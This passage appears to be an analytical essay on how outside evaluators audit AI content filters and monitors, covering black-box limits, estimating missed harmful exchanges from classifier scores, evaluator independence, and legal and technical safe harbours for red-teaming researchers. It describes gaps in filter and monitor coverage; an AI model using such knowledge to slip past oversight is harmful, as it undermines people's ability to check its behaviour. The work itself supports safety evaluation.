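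One of the paper's objections to black-box testing is that auditors can't study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. This is less true now than in 2024, because some APIs report when a filter has acted. But to study the model itself, auditors still need a version without the filter, like the one SecureBio had.

Access to source code and server settings would be most useful for finding silent interventions. An evaluator who could read the software that routes requests to Claude Fable 5 could have found the hidden safeguard without comparing thousands of answers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the risk depends partly on whether monitors cover every place where a company runs the model. The same is true of filters, and an outsider who tests one product can easily miss a gap in another.

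Evaluators with access to classifier scores can estimate the errors a filter would make at thresholds the company isn't using. Suppose a filter blocks anything scoring 0.50 or above. An evaluator takes ten million exchanges from its logs, groups them by score, and has experts label 400 random exchanges from each group. The numbers are invented.

| Score | Exchanges | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in total |
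|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or above (blocked) | 5,000 | 300 of 400 | 3,750 |
| 0.10 to 0.49 | 50,000 | 20 of 400 | 2,500 |
| Below 0.10 | 9,945,000 | 0 of 400 | 0 to about 75,000 |

About a quarter of the blocks are mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would catch roughly 2,500 more harmful exchanges but block about 47,500 more harmless ones.

The last row is hard to estimate even for an insider. When a random sample of *n* items contains no harmful ones, the true share could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is 0.75%, or nearly 75,000 missed exchanges, so the filter's recall could be anywhere from about 5% to 60%. Ruling out more than 1,000 misses in that group would require labeling about 30,000 exchanges and finding all of them harmless. Running known harmful prompts through the filter and counting how many score below 0.10 would take less work, although real attackers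 may write different prompts. An evaluator with access to logs could measure false positives within days but would still struggle to measure false negatives.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by developers. Anthropic's billing rules state that three categories of refusal have "low volumes of false positives". An evaluator could test this claim by labeling a sample of refusals from each category and publishing the percentage that were false positives.

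Ordinary testing is still useful when evaluators have inside access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. An evaluator inside the company may be testing a copy with different settings from the live service. Sending the same prompts from an ordinary customer account would help reveal any difference.

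### Who controls the evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor after a bad report. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

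Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, so the criticism doesn't account for the company giving up its veto. But the companies still choose their evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable checks, though a company could use them to keep out a critic.

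Money is less of a problem for the nonprofits. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its research assessment, though it accepted free use of the models. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The nonprofits may depend more on access, since an evaluator that specialises in working inside companies needs them to keep letting it in.

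The commercial evaluators have closer ties. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. This is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

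METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is the best evidence on how a company treats criticism. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement appeared in the first line of the summary.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out earlier, in October, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this one review, but readers can't tell from published reviews how often a company uses its veto, because a vetoed review would never appear.

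On September 12, OpenAI's Altman promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. Apollo considers its terms too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* on December 4. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mowshowitz agrees that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, but he welcomes them because OpenAI ran them voluntarily. OpenAI calls the pilots a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

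Companies have legitimate security concerns. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Such incidents are a good reason to keep evaluators on company computers, but a weaker reason to limit which questions they can ask.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never work inside either company, so they test moderation from ordinary accounts. Testing for false negatives requires sending harmful requests, which can look just like abuse. A researcher could lose access halfway through a study and be unable to repeat it.

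The risk of being banned probably skews the public evidence. Sending a thousand dangerous chemistry questions is much more likely to get someone banned than sending a thousand harmless ones, and terms of use that forbid attempts to get around safeguards add the possibility of legal action. Researchers therefore have more reason to study wrongful refusals than to study dangerous requests that get through.

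*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies offer researchers two protections. A *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to sue people for safety research done in good faith and reported responsibly. A *technical safe harbour* protects these researchers' accounts from suspension. To keep attackers from claiming to be researchers, companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. The paper argues that companies' own access programmes are no substitute, because the companies decide who gets access.

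If a company protects a tester's account from bans, the tester can't find out when an ordinary user would have lost access. The company could solve this by recording each warning or suspension the account would have received and showing it to the tester.

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme has a similar drawback, because tests of the more permissive model it gives security teams don't show what the public gets. To avoid this, a safe harbour would have to leave the model and its filters unchanged.

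Companies' general commitments don't clearly show how far they have adopted the proposal. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*, for instance, mention several ways to report security vulnerabilities. These help a researcher who has already found a flaw, but they don't by themselves protect the account used to find it.
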